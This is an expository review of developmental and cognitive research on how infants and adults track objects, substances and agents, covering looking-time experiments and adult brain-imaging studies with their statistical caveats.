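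In other experiments by Spelke's group, infants as young as three months looked longer when a hidden object turned up somewhere it could not have reached by a continuous path, whereas infants under eight months showed no preference for outcomes that violated smoothness. But according to *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, Bremner and colleagues later found that four-month-olds tolerate changes of speed behind a screen more readily than older infants do, but do not treat an object that bounces out of sight as the same object when it comes back. Some changes of direction therefore do seem to disrupt tracking at this age.

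Infants' eye movements show a different pattern from their looking times. In a 1978 study by Moore, Borton and Darby, five-month-olds tracked a moving object less well when it reappeared too soon from behind a wide screen, which violates smoothness. Their tracking was not disrupted when the object failed to appear in a gap, which violates continuity. By nine months, both violations disrupted tracking. If looking time were only a more sensitive measure of the same knowledge, it should also have revealed an expectation of smoothness. Spelke and colleagues therefore suggest that visual tracking and looking time may draw on different mechanisms. Their suggestion depends partly on the weak smoothness results, but it gives a reason not to treat one kind of response as a complete record of what infants know.

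### More than three objects

Infants fail abruptly when the number of hidden objects goes from three to four. In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, a 2002 study by Feigenson, Carey and Hauser, 10- and 12-month-old infants watched an experimenter put crackers into two containers one at a time, then crawled to the container they wanted. They chose the larger number when the choice was one versus two or two versus three, but did no better than chance with three versus four, two versus four, and three versus six.

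Infants who could see the crackers chose six over three, so a lack of interest in the extra crackers does not explain the failure. A general difficulty with comparing quantities does not explain it either. If infants were estimating rough amounts, two against four should have been easier than two against three, because four is twice two and three is only one and a half times two.

Feigenson and Carey (2003), in *Tracking individuals via object-files*, tested for the same limit by measuring a different response. Infants of about fourteen and a half months reached through a slit into a box to find ping-pong balls. In some trials, an infant saw two balls go in, but the experimenter secretly took one out through the back. After the infant retrieved the remaining ball, the experimenters measured how long she kept searching over the next ten seconds. They compared this with her search time in trials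 where she had already retrieved every ball she had seen go in.

The infants searched longer for a missing ball when they had seen two or three go into the box. When they had seen four go in and got two back, they searched no longer than when the box should have been empty. They had not even kept the information that four is more than two. Only 16 of the 32 infants in this experiment took the four-ball test, but Stahl and Feigenson (2014), in *Social knowledge facilitates chunking in infancy*, cite several later search experiments with the same result. They also cite studies using other methods that found good memory for up to three items and poor memory beyond that.

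Feigenson and Carey explain the limit with the object file, a concept from research on adult vision. An object file is a temporary record of one object, which can include properties such as size. A mental pointer connects the record to the object and stays attached as the object moves. There are only about three pointers, so a fourth object gets no record. In the cracker task, infants preferred one large cracker to two small ones if it had more surface area than the two combined. They apparently added up the sizes stored in their object files. But in the search task, they responded to the number of balls, not their total volume.

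Infants can also estimate large numbers, but this ability fails on different comparisons. Six-month-olds can distinguish numbers of dots that differ by a factor of two (8 from 16, and 16 from 32), but not by a factor of one and a half (8 from 12, or 16 from 24). With hidden crackers, infants show the opposite pattern, succeeding with two and three but failing with two and four. Ratio alone cannot explain both patterns. The ages and methods differ, so this is not a clean crossover, but it illustrates how the comparisons infants fail can distinguish two representations that would otherwise both count as "knowing about number".

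The set-size limit is much less specific to objects than cohesion is. Adults' short-term visual memory has a similar limit, which Stahl and Feigenson describe as already present in infancy. A system that loses track of the fourth object may have run out of general memory, so this failure alone is poor evidence of an object system.

### The same limits in adults

In a multiple-object tracking task, an adult watches identical items move around a screen and tries to track a few that the experimenter marked at the start. Adults who track four of eight items are right about 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Feigenson and Carey point out that people would score this well if they tracked three perfectly and guessed about the fourth. If the guess is right half the time, the expected score is (3 + 0.5)/4, or 87.5 per cent.

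Cohesion affects adults' tracking too. Scholl reports that, after seeing the infant results with sand, he and vanMarle tested whether adults could track items that violated cohesion. In their 2003 experiments, items that poured from place to place like a substance were harder to track than items that moved as whole objects. Mitroff, Scholl and Wynn tested the object file more directly in 2004. People normally respond faster to information when it reappears on the same moving object that carried it before. When the object split in two as it moved, some of this advantage remained, but performance was significantly worse. The limit seems milder in adults than in infants, who lost track of quantity when an object split.

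Adults have difficulty tracking something that pours, even though they know what a pile of sand is and can think of a herd or an army as one thing. The adult experiments are therefore a useful check on the explanation that infants fail because they have little experience of sand. They also show that a person can have a concept of something that the tracking system handles badly.

### A system for bounded, connected bodies

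These results suggest that infants have a system that creates a record for each bounded, connected body and follows it along a continuous path. It can track about three bodies at once. If something is not cohesive, the system either does not create a record for it or cannot keep the record up to date.

The evidence has also helped to show that a body can change shape and still count as an object for infants. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) listed rigidity among four principles that infants use to divide a scene into objects, but eight-month-olds later succeeded with the soft putty behind two screens. The one-screen failure still suggests that flexible objects are harder to track.

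The argument for a single system is stronger in adults than in infants. In adults, the limit on number and the difficulty with cohesion both appear in tracking tasks with moving items. In infants, different studies found the limits using different methods, at ages from 4 to 14 months. The case for connecting the infant limits rests partly on their similarity to the adult ones. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues give two further reasons to think infants use object files. Infants and adults both rely heavily on where and when things appear when deciding how many there are, and infants do worse when a task makes them revise their memory of the hidden objects more often.

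### Baillargeon's principle of persistence

Renée Baillargeon, a developmental psychologist, thinks continuity and cohesion are two consequences of a more general principle. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) propose that infants expect objects to persist through time with all their properties. They expect an object not to vanish, jump from place to place or pass through another object. They also expect it to keep its size, shape, pattern and colour, which Spelke's principles do not require.

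Testing whether infants notice changes in these properties should decide between the accounts. Early experiments seemed to favour Spelke, because infants often failed to notice when an object changed shape or colour behind a screen. Baillargeon's explanation is that infants expect properties to stay the same but can detect changes only in the properties they included in their representation of the event. Hespos and Baillargeon found independent evidence in 2001 that infants represent an object's height in some kinds of event and leave it out in others. Infants of four and a half months were surprised when a tall object disappeared behind a screen too short to hide it, but not when it disappeared inside a container that was too short.

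An infant's failure to notice a colour change is weak evidence against the principle of persistence, because the infant may not have included colour in its representation of the object. Any failure could be explained by a missing property in this way, which makes the principle harder to test. Researchers can derive a real prediction from the theory only when they can say beforehand which properties infants will include.

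Sand is a harder case for Baillargeon's principle. In the two-screen experiment, a whole pile of sand disappeared, a much larger change than a difference in colour. If the principle covered all physical things, it would predict that infants would be surprised. Baillargeon states it in terms of objects, so she can reply that it does not apply to sand, but then she needs a condition for what infants treat as an object, much like Spelke's. The two accounts disagree about what infants expect of an object once they are tracking it, but not obviously about which things infants can track.

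Cohesion also has two roles that are easy to confuse. In some studies, infants looked longer when an object broke apart as it moved, which shows that they expect objects to hold together. In the split-cracker and block studies, infants lost track of things that had come apart. Persistence explains the longer looking, but we still need an account of how infants keep track of individual objects to explain why they lose track of them.

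### Perception or thought

Brian Scholl argues that at least some core knowledge grows out of mid-level vision, and may even be identical to it. Mid-level vision is the processing that organises a scene into surfaces and objects before a person recognises or reasons about them. On this view, infants are surprised when an object vanishes because of how they see the world, and don't need a theory of how objects behave.

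The best evidence for this is the match between infants and adults, which Scholl points out led to successful predictions in both directions. The infant results with sand led researchers to test cohesion in adult tracking, and the adult experiment with splitting objects then led to the infant experiment with crackers. These successes would be surprising if the two fields were studying unrelated systems.

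Spelke has moved some way towards this position. She now writes, "I once proposed, wrongly, that objects are not grasped by a perceptual system", but she still places core knowledge between perception and belief, partly because infants' representations last longer than momentary perceptions. Scholl replies that adults' object files can survive an interruption of at least eight seconds. In Feigenson and Carey's search task, infants could hold the ball they had retrieved for up to ten seconds before the experimenters began measuring their search. They had to remember the missing ball for a similar length of time, so duration does not clearly separate infants' knowledge from adults' vision.

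Scholl acknowledges cases where infants' core knowledge and adults' mid-level vision don't match. The words infants hear can change how they track objects, yet adults' mid-level vision seems to be mostly unaffected by language. Adults' visual processing can also work out the shape of an object under a cloth, an ability that most descriptions of infants' core knowledge leave out. Without a rule for predicting which abilities should match, researchers can too easily count the matches as support and leave the mismatches for later research.

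This dispute is about where the object system belongs in the sequence from seeing to thinking. Both sides accept that cohesion limits what the system can track, so more evidence that infants fail to track sand would not settle the question. A more informative experiment would test whether information from outside vision, such as a word or a learned fact, can change which things infants track.

### What infants expect of liquids and sand

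Susan Hespos, Lance Rips and their colleagues have produced the most direct challenge to the idea that infants' early physical knowledge is limited to objects. In a 2009 study, which Anderson and colleagues summarise, five-month-olds watched a cup of liquid tilt and rotate, and saw its surface shift. They then looked longer if the contents tumbled out like a solid than if they poured. In another experiment, the same motion led infants to expect a solid cylinder to pass through the surface. Infants who had seen evidence of a solid showed the reverse pattern.

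A 2016 study extended this to sand, which infants expected to pass through a grid, and to tiny glass balls. Few infants have seen a cup of tiny glass balls, so they had probably not learned about each material separately. Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. However, Huntley-Fenner and colleagues also cite work by Baillargeon in which infants looked longer when sand poured into a closed container came out of the other end.

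All these results might still depend on knowledge of objects, because an infant could classify the contents of the cup as "not an object" and expect the opposite of whatever an object would do. Anderson and colleagues designed their pouring experiments to rule this out. Two apples remain two apples wherever they fall, but two cups of sand make one pile or two depending on where someone pours them, so an infant could not predict the right number of piles just by reversing a rule about objects.

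In their first experiment, five-month-olds saw one cup pour in one stream or two cups pour in separate streams. Of 34 infants, 24 looked longer when the number of piles was wrong. The effect was reliable for two cups and just short of significance for one (p = 0.055). The eight-month-olds failed with sand in a task that also involved one or two hidden piles, but the two tasks made different demands on memory. The five-month-olds had watched the same pouring event at least six times before the test, and both streams fell at once. The eight-month-olds had to remember a hidden pile while a second one was poured.

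Because the cups are solid objects, infants might also have expected one pile per cup without representing separate portions of sand. Anderson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which one cup poured in two places or two cups poured into a single stream, so that the number of cups and the number of pours disagreed. Of 32 infants, 15 looked longer when the piles matched the number of pours and 17 when they matched the number of cups. The infants were not relying on cups alone or pours alone, since they would then have consistently expected the piles to match that cue. At five months, infants seem to need the cups and the pours to agree.

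Anderson and colleagues read Spelke and Kinzler as claiming that infants have principled expectations about objects but not about substances. The experiments with liquids and sand are strong evidence against that claim. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that infants cannot follow a hidden portion of sand as an individual, because infants can know that sand will pour through a grid without keeping track of which sand it is. The experiments also don't supply the missing crossover between sand and solids, because infants in the solid-object conditions had the right expectations too.

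## How infants treat agents differently from objects

Spelke and Kinzler claimed that infants do not apply the principles of cohesion, continuity and contact to agents. Infants who can follow a hidden block might be expected to follow a hidden person in the same way, since a person's body holds together at least as well as a block. Spelke and Kinzler cited one study for each part of their claim, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

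### The evidence that agents are exempt

Cohesion is the least secure part of the claim. Spelke and Kinzler cite only a 1998 conference paper by Vishton, Stulac and Calhoun for it, whose title refers to infants' reaching for rectangles, ovals and faces. According to an NIH summary of Peter Vishton's research, young infants tend to reach for the outer edges of one object at a time, so an infant's reach suggests which parts of a display she takes to be connected. Whether infants would lose track of an agent that came apart, as they do with a cracker, is a separate question.

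*Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?* (Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn, 2004) tested whether infants expect people to move along continuous paths, as objects do. It adapted a two-screen event that Spelke and colleagues had used with a cylinder, replacing the cylinder with either an inanimate block or a person walking. When the block crossed the gap between the screens, five-month-olds expected one block, and when nothing appeared in the gap, they expected two. With people, they looked equally long at one person and at two, whether or not someone had appeared in the gap.

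Infants are usually right to treat people and objects differently, but here they would be mistaken, since people can't jump from place to place either. Such a mistake would be good evidence that infants represent people separately from objects. However, the conclusion depends on infants showing no preference, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues advise caution about a null result. Infants may have had no expectation about the number of people, or they may have found people so interesting that a real expectation didn't affect how long they looked. *Is an infant a people person?*, a critical reply, also urges caution and objects that the proposal leaves out how infants learn about people.

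The evidence on contact is better, because one experiment compared people and objects directly and found different results. Spelke and Kinzler cite a 1995 chapter by Spelke, Phillips and Woodward for it, but *Infants' Expectations about the Motion of Animate versus Inanimate Objects* (Woodward, Phillips and Spelke, 1993) first reported it. The researchers showed films to 32 infants of about seven months. Half the infants saw a man and a woman, and the other half saw a box and a cylinder, each taller than most children, which hidden helpers pushed on wheels.

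A large screen hid the middle of the scene. One figure stood still, half hidden at the right of the screen. The other came in from the left and went behind the screen, and the figure on the right then moved away. The same thing then happened in reverse. The infants could not see whether the figures touched. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters showed them the event without the screen. In one version the figures collided, and in the other they stopped a foot apart. The table gives average total looking times.

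| | Collision | Stopped a foot apart |
|---|---|---|
| Box and cylinder | 48.2 s | 57.7 s |
| Man and woman | 49.1 s | 40.3 s |

With the box and cylinder, 12 of 16 infants looked longer when there was no collision, which suggests that they had assumed a collision behind the screen. With people, 10 of 16 looked longer at the collision. The two groups differed reliably, but the tests were one-tailed, counting only differences in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, 12 of 16 would not quite be significant (p = 0.08). The result with objects does, however, agree with an earlier study by Ball, who used a similar event with boxes.

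The experiment shows that seven-month-olds do not assume that something must hit a person before the person can move. It doesn't show that infants saw one person influence the other from a distance, because they may have thought that the second person just decided to leave. The collision between the people was also a full-body slam, which infants may have found odd for reasons unrelated to what makes people move. Woodward and colleagues suggest that infants may expect people to avoid collisions.

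Later experiments support this narrower conclusion. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, found that when an inanimate object flies out from behind a screen, 10- and 12-month-olds expect to find a human hand there, not another inanimate object. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, notes that infants have no such expectation if the flying thing has fur, eyes and legs, presumably because it could have launched itself. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing who dunnit*, review studies with the same pattern. Infants expect an inert object to start moving when, and only when, another moving thing touches it, but they don't apply this rule to people and other things that can move by themselves.

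### People are still solid

If infants did not see people as material objects at all, they should accept a person passing through a wall. Saxe and colleagues tested this with 34 five-month-olds, the same age as the infants in the continuity study. Infants watched either a toy train or a live human hand and arm slide along a track and pass behind a small panel. The experimenters then placed a wall on the stage, its top visible above the panel. A short wall stopped before the track, leaving room to pass. A long wall blocked the track completely, yet the train or hand still came out on the other side.

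Infants looked longer at the impossible event in both cases, averaging 12.3 seconds against 8.7 for the train and 11.7 against 8.5 for the hand. Most infants looked longer at the impossible event, 12 of 18 with the train and 13 of 16 with the hand.

Five-month-olds seem to apply at least one physical principle, solidity, to people. The effect of the blocked track was significant for the hand on its own, again on a one-tailed test. Saxe and colleagues conclude that infants apply solidity equally to people and objects, but "equally" is too strong for these data. The effect averaged 3.4 seconds, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in this effect between train and hand runs from −4.2 to 5.0 seconds, so infants might expect solidity considerably less of people than of trains.

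This is harder to reconcile with the continuity study. Saxe and colleagues doubt the explanation that infants believe people are solid but can move discontinuously, because solidity and continuity are closely connected. An infant who thought a hand could vanish on one side of the wall and reappear on the other should have seen nothing wrong with the blocked track.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The arm stretched in from the left edge of the stage throughout the event, so at the end infants saw an arm on one side of the panel and a hand on the other. For the hand to have jumped over the wall, it would have had to separate from the arm. An infant who doesn't expect people to move continuously could therefore still be surprised by this event, because they expect a person to stay in one piece.

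Saxe and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that infants assume people can take routes the infants cannot see. Infants often watch a parent leave by one door and come back through another, but they have never seen a parent walk through a wall. On this view, infants in the continuity study thought the person might have gone round the back, whereas a hand on a blocked track had no such route. A direct test would first show infants that there is no way round, then repeat the two-screen event with a person. If infants then expected two people, it would mean they had already been applying continuity to people in the original study.

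### Two systems, or one system with exceptions

In 1993, Woodward and colleagues had already described two possibilities that their result left open. Infants might at first keep people and inanimate objects entirely separate, and so fail to understand that people are also subject to continuity and solidity. Or they might understand from the beginning that people are both animate and physical. The solidity result is evidence against complete separation, at least by five months.

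According to Saxe and colleagues, most of the evidence that infants see human actions as goal-directed comes from experiments that showed only hands and arms. They use this to answer a possible defense of complete separation, which is that infants see a whole person as an agent but a hand as an ordinary object.

They suggest that the object and agent systems both represent the same body at once. In most versions of the core knowledge theory, each system has its own detectors, which work in parallel and respond to different features. The same moving body could then register as a face, an agent and a material object. Representing something as an agent would rule out representing it as an object only if one system could suppress the other. This account predicts that infants treat people as solid, and it can explain the continuity result if infants allow for hidden routes. To explain the result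 on contact, it must also assume that the agent system can override the object system's predictions. An object system that treated a standing person like any other body would predict that the person stays put until something hits them, and infants apparently do not expect this.

A third possibility is that infants have one system for physical reasoning and apply its principles selectively. Baillargeon, Wu and colleagues, in *Young infants' expectations about self-propelled objects*, distinguish within physical reasoning between inert objects and objects that can move themselves. Infants might expect everything to be solid and to move continuously, but expect only inert things to need a push. This would explain, without appealing to goals or minds, why infants expect people to be solid but don't expect them to need contact in order to move.

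Experiments on people can't distinguish between these two accounts, because people both propel themselves and have goals. A better test would use a plain box that starts and stops by itself but never pursues a goal. If infants accepted that this box could start moving without being touched, either by itself or because of another such box, then self-propulsion would be enough to exempt an object from the contact principle. The exemption would then be poor evidence for an agent system. The case for an agent system has to rest mainly on what infants expect of agents but not of objects.

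### Goals

The best-known expectation of this kind comes from a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, in which infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two toys. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions, so the hand could either follow its old path to the other toy or take a new path to the same toy. Infants who had remembered only the movement should find the new path more surprising, while those who had understood the action's goal should be more surprised when the hand reached for the other toy.

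Kuhlmeier and colleagues describe a finding that six-month-olds expected a hand to keep reaching for the same toy after the toy had moved, but had no such expectation when an inanimate rod made the same movements. This fits a wider pattern that Molina (2004) describes, in which infants become sensitive to differences between people and inanimate objects within their first six months.

The rod control shows that infants are not responding only to movement towards a toy. On its own, it doesn't show whether they are responding to goals or to hands, which they know much better than rods. Experiments with animated shapes help separate these explanations, since shapes have no hands or faces.

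### Efficient means

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animated shape that took a roundabout path past a barrier to reach its goal. Once the researchers removed the barrier, infants looked longer when the shape repeated its detour than when it went straight to the goal. They had already seen the detour many times, so if they were responding only to the novelty of the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path. Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect agents to achieve their goals by efficient means, given the obstacles.

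Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, used an even closer control. Their 14-month-olds watched two shapes move a ball across a screen. One shape pushed the ball through a gap in a wall, and the other collected it and put it on a stack. In the test, the shapes took identical paths in two films that differed only in which barriers the experimenters had edited out. The same detour was necessary in one film and pointless in the other, and infants looked longer when it was pointless.

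A second group of 16 infants saw a subtler inefficiency. Each shape took the shortest route for its own part of the job, but the pair could have travelled a shorter total distance by using a different gap. Infants looked longer at this event too (p = 0.006). Because neither shape was inefficient by itself, the infants must have related both shapes' movements to the final goal. The effect was stronger when infants saw the inefficient film first. A companion study with younger infants was inconclusive.

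Infants must identify a goal before they can expect efficiency, because a curved path is inefficient only if the shape is trying to get somewhere. If they see no goal, a detour should not surprise them. Efficiency is a useful signature of agent representation because none of the three object principles predicts that an unchanged path should become surprising when a barrier is removed.

### Contingent interaction

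Infants can also identify an agent from the way it responds to others. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) describes a 1972 study by John Watson in which two-month-olds could control a toy above their crib by moving their heads. The infants moved their heads more and began to coo and smile at the toy. Infants showed no comparable response when the toy moved independently of them.

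Susan Johnson and colleagues extended this idea to attention. An unfamiliar furry object responded to an infant's sounds and movements, then turned towards one of two other objects. Infants tended to look where it had turned. In the control condition, the object looked the same and turned in the same way, but its earlier behaviour had not depended on what the infant did, and infants did not follow its turn. Other researchers obtained similar results with a robot that had no human-like face.

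Tauzin and Gergely asked what kind of response infants look for. They showed 10-month-olds two drop-shaped figures that stayed still and took turns producing three-sound sequences. The figures always replied promptly, but the relation between one sequence and the next differed between groups. One figure then turned towards one of two objects. The table shows, on a logarithmic scale, how the proportion of looking at each object changed from the period before the turn. Each group had 48 infants.

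| Replies | Example of a reply to A–B–C | Object the figure faced | Other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | A–B–C | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Partly predictable | A–D–E | 0.060 | −0.009 |
| Random | D–E–F | 0.023 | 0.021 |

Only the infants who had heard partly predictable replies looked reliably more at the object the figure faced. Tauzin and Gergely argue that replies in a real exchange are also partly predictable. If one speaker only repeats the other, neither learns anything new, and if the replies are random, neither speaker is responding to what the other said.

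Another explanation is that moderately predictable sequences engage infants more, and that more engaged infants follow any movement. Infants generally prefer events that are neither too predictable nor too random. But two findings make this explanation less likely. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they looked at the figure itself, and in an earlier experiment, infants did not follow the turn of a single figure that had produced variable sounds on its own. A remaining weakness is that the three groups were not tested together, since only the group with random replies was new and the other two came from the earlier study.

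### One agent should not work against itself

Infants use boundaries and paths to tell one object from two. Recent experiments suggest that they can count agents partly by their goals.

Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, showed nine-month-olds two gloved hands on a table. A screen hid whoever was behind them, and infants had already seen that the hands could belong to one person or two. The white-gloved hand collected three blocks and reached for a fourth, but the black-gloved hand grabbed its wrist. The screen then rose to reveal either one person or two. In a baseline condition, the hands moved the same way, but the experimenters had edited the fourth block out of the film. Infants do not usually treat a reach towards an empty space as having a goal, so this version showed little sign of a conflict.

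In the first experiment, with 32 infants, those in the baseline condition looked longer at two people (15.0 seconds) than at one (11.2 seconds), probably because two people are more interesting. After the conflict, infants looked about equally long at two people (10.4 seconds) and at one (10.8 seconds). The change was only just significant (p = 0.044), and infants did not clearly prefer one person to two.

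Mascaro and Kovács therefore ran a second experiment, which they preregistered by publishing their plan in advance. This time 32 infants saw both versions, and the screen always rose to reveal one person. The infants looked for 14.6 seconds after the conflict version and 9.7 seconds after the baseline version (p = 0.003). The difference appeared only in infants who saw the conflict version first. Those who saw the baseline version first had already seen one person wearing both gloves, and may no longer have been surprised by it.

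One person can easily grab their own wrist, so both outcomes were physically possible and object principles give no reason to expect two people. The hands also moved the same way with and without the block. The result is good evidence that nine-month-olds connect a set of goals to a single individual. In an experiment with 15-month-olds, Mascaro and Kovács found a similar expectation about communication. When one person pointed to one box and then another, infants searched where she had pointed last, but when two people each pointed to a different box, infants favoured neither.

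### The disputed preference for helpers

J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues made the more famous claim that infants prefer characters who help others achieve their goals to characters who get in the way. A later large replication led by Kelsey Lucca did not reproduce this preference. Mascaro and Kovács cite that replication and several other critical studies as part of a continuing debate about whether the preference is real and what it means.

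Infants' failure to prefer the helper is not direct evidence that they cannot attribute goals. To prefer the helper, an infant has to recognise that a character is trying to do something, understand that another character helped or hindered it, remember which character did which, and care enough about this to choose the helper. Infants who can identify goals might fail at any later step, or might not evaluate characters in this way.

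The helper studies are still a warning about the method, because the original results were influential and seemed clear. Several findings about agents also come from groups of about 16 infants, and some rely on one-tailed tests. The evidence on goals is more secure than any one of those experiments, because researchers have found related effects with hands, shapes and unfamiliar objects. But the continuity result with people is a single null result, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on it until other laboratories repeat it.

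### What each system predicts for the same event

Kuhlmeier and colleagues describe the differences in how infants treat people and objects as a double dissociation. Infants expect blocks to move continuously but apparently do not expect this of people, and they attribute goals to a human arm but not to a rod. Contact is a safer choice than continuity for the object half of this comparison. Infants expect a box to move only if another box touches it, but they do not expect this of a person. For the agent half, they expect a hand, but not a rod, to keep pursuing the same toy. A general difficulty in following people could not explain both results, because infants make the more specific prediction about objects in one case and about people in the other.

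The two halves of the crossover come from different infants of different ages, so it is less clean than a crossover from a single experiment. Like any breakdown test, it also does not show whether separate parts of the brain are responsible.

The predictions help researchers design a breakdown test for infants or a network, because the same event can be surprising under one interpretation and ordinary under the other. The detour is the hardest to test fairly because, although its object prediction follows from the principles, a shape that changes direction by itself may start to look like an agent. Researchers would need to make the moving thing clearly inert, for example by showing something carrying or pushing it along the same path. The last row is a control, since a system that represents people as solid bodies should be surprised under either interpretation.

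| Event | Prediction for an object | Prediction for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap in the path:** something goes behind one screen and a lookalike comes out from behind another, with nothing visible in between | There must be two objects | Disputed. One agent may have taken a hidden route, but if there is no such route, there should be two |
| **Action at a distance:** one figure stops short of another, which then moves off | Surprising, because nothing touched the second figure | Not surprising, because an agent can start moving by itself or respond to another agent |
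| **Detour with no obstacle:** something takes a long way round to a place it could have reached directly | Not surprising, as long as the path is unbroken | Surprising, if the agent's goal is clear |
| **Blocked path:** something passes through a solid wall | Surprising | Surprising |

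## Evidence from adult brain imaging

Most of the evidence about where the brain represents objects, substances and agents comes from adults, who can lie still in a scanner for an hour or more and follow instructions. The main method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain cell activity. A scan divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, or voxels, and researchers compare how strongly each voxel responds to different stimuli.

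### Finding a region before testing it

A region with a particular function sits in a slightly different place in each person's brain, so averaging many brains blurs it with its neighbours. A functional localizer avoids this by finding the region in each person separately. Participants see two sets of stimuli, and researchers select the voxels that respond more to one set. They then measure how those voxels respond to new stimuli.

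Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun did much to popularise this method with *The Fusiform Face Area* (1997). They compared brain responses to faces and to assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 people, an area of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces. This result has several possible explanations. Faces may attract more attention, the area may respond to any part of a human body, or it may be more active when people tell individuals apart, which they tend to do with faces more than with objects such as cups and chairs.

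After locating the area in each person, the researchers tested these alternatives. In five people, the area responded more to faces than to houses, and more to intact faces than to scrambled ones. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, including when people had to match one face or hand to the next. Hands were a useful comparison because they are also human and matching them requires attention to small differences.

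Selecting a region in advance also reduces the number of statistical tests. If researchers test 50,000 voxels separately at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 2,500 will pass by chance. With a single region, they need only one test for each question.

Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, credits the localizer with much of the evidence that the human cortex contains many specialised regions. But locating a region does not show what it does. Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account*, argues that perceptual expertise explains why faces seem special. On this view, the face area responds to faces because people have so much practice telling them apart. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* describes experiments in which the area also responded to other objects that people were expert at recognising, such as cars and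 birds, but notes later evidence that face-like features in the stimuli caused some of these responses. Researchers still discuss both views.

### Why researchers need two sets of data

Researchers have to select voxels with one set of measurements and estimate their response with another. Every measurement combines a real preference with random noise:

measured preference = true preference + noise

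Suppose that none of 1,000 voxels actually responds more strongly to solid objects than to liquids. If a researcher selects the 100 voxels with the largest measured difference in favor of objects, that difference is due to noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the selected voxels will show an average difference of about 1.75 standard deviations. In a second scan, the noise is new, so the same 100 voxels should average about zero. When there is a real difference, using the same data to select the voxels and to measure the difference exaggerates its size.

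In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the name "double dipping" for the mistake of using the same data to select what to analyze and to test it. Researchers at the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B. When they selected voxels that responded more to A than to another condition, D, and then tested the same data, A appeared to produce a stronger response than B (p < 0.01). The false difference disappeared when they selected the region with independent data. The mistake can also occur outside brain imaging. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their initial activity and then use the same measurements to test whether the groups change differently.

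### Solid objects and flowing substances

In *Dissociable cortical regions represent things and stuff in the human brain*, Paulun, Pramod and colleagues (2025) used localizers to study the boundary between objects and substances. They made four-second animations of rigid objects, deformable objects, liquids and grains. Each material appeared in the same 30 scenes, going down stairs, falling onto an obstacle or moving inside a tilting transparent box. Each of the two experiments had usable data from 14 adults. Participants only had to press a button when a material changed colour. In the second experiment, they also kept their eyes on a fixed point, in case people look at objects and substances differently.

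The researchers first located two areas in each person. The lateral occipital complex, towards the back and side of the brain, responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones and helps determine an object's shape. The frontoparietal physics network responds more when people judge which way a tower of blocks will fall than when they judge whether it has more blue or yellow blocks. Earlier studies had tested both areas almost entirely with rigid objects.

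Both areas responded to all four materials, so neither area as a whole is dedicated to solid objects. The physics network responded somewhat more to objects than to substances, with responses of 0.73 and 0.56 in the first experiment (Cohen's d = 0.71) and 0.46 and 0.39 in the second (d = 0.29). The lateral occipital complex showed no significant difference between objects and substances.

The study's double dissociation is between smaller regions inside or next to these areas. Paulun and colleagues combined the data from all 28 people, used the odd-numbered scanning runs to find regions that responded more to either objects or substances, and measured those regions' responses in the even-numbered runs. An upper part of the lateral occipital complex responded more to objects, and a lower part responded more to substances. Several parts of the physics network also responded more to objects,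 while a neighbouring region responded more to substances. The substance regions first appeared only in the right hemisphere, but an exploratory analysis found the same response pattern at the matching locations in the left hemisphere.

The study found a crossover in activation. No participant lost an ability, and a region that responds more strongly to liquids may still respond to solids. However, greater attention to the videos of objects cannot fully explain the crossover.

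Differences in appearance are harder to rule out, because sand looks grainy in any video. A region on the underside of the brain also responded more to substances than to objects, but it responded no more to the materials than to a control video of moving noise. Paulun and colleagues suspect that it responds to features such as texture. They required the regions in their main result to respond more to the materials than to the noise, which makes a purely visual explanation less likely for those regions. Still, they acknowledge that the split in the lateral occipital complex might reflect the different shapes of objects and substances.

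The brain may also use different kinds of model for solids and fluids. Computer programs usually represent a solid object as a mesh, which describes its surface, and a fluid as a collection of particles. Other studies have found that an object-based model best predicts people's judgments about solids and a particle-based model best predicts their judgments about liquids. But separate formats aren't necessary, since the software that produced the animations simulated all four materials with a single particle-based engine.

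### Surprising objects and surprising actions

In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (2024), Shari Liu and colleagues studied the boundary between objects and agents. They scanned adults' brains during violation-of-expectation tests based on infant experiments. The unexpected physical events included one solid object passing through another. In the unexpected psychological events, an agent changed its goal or took a needlessly long route.

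Researchers used brain imaging to study what kind of processing makes people respond to unexpected physical events and actions. If the processing is domain-specific, a region for objects should respond more to unexpected physical events than to expected ones, without showing the same difference for actions. A region for agents should show this difference for actions but not for physical events.

If the processing is domain-general, both kinds of surprise should increase activity in the same regions. These could be early visual areas, if unexpected events just contain more novel visual features. If surprise makes people concentrate, the regions could instead belong to the multiple demand network, which becomes more active during many kinds of difficult tasks.

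Liu and colleagues located the object and agent regions by showing participants pairs of dots that moved either like physical objects or as if they were interacting socially. The object regions were in the supramarginal gyrus, part of the parietal lobe, and the agent regions were in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain.

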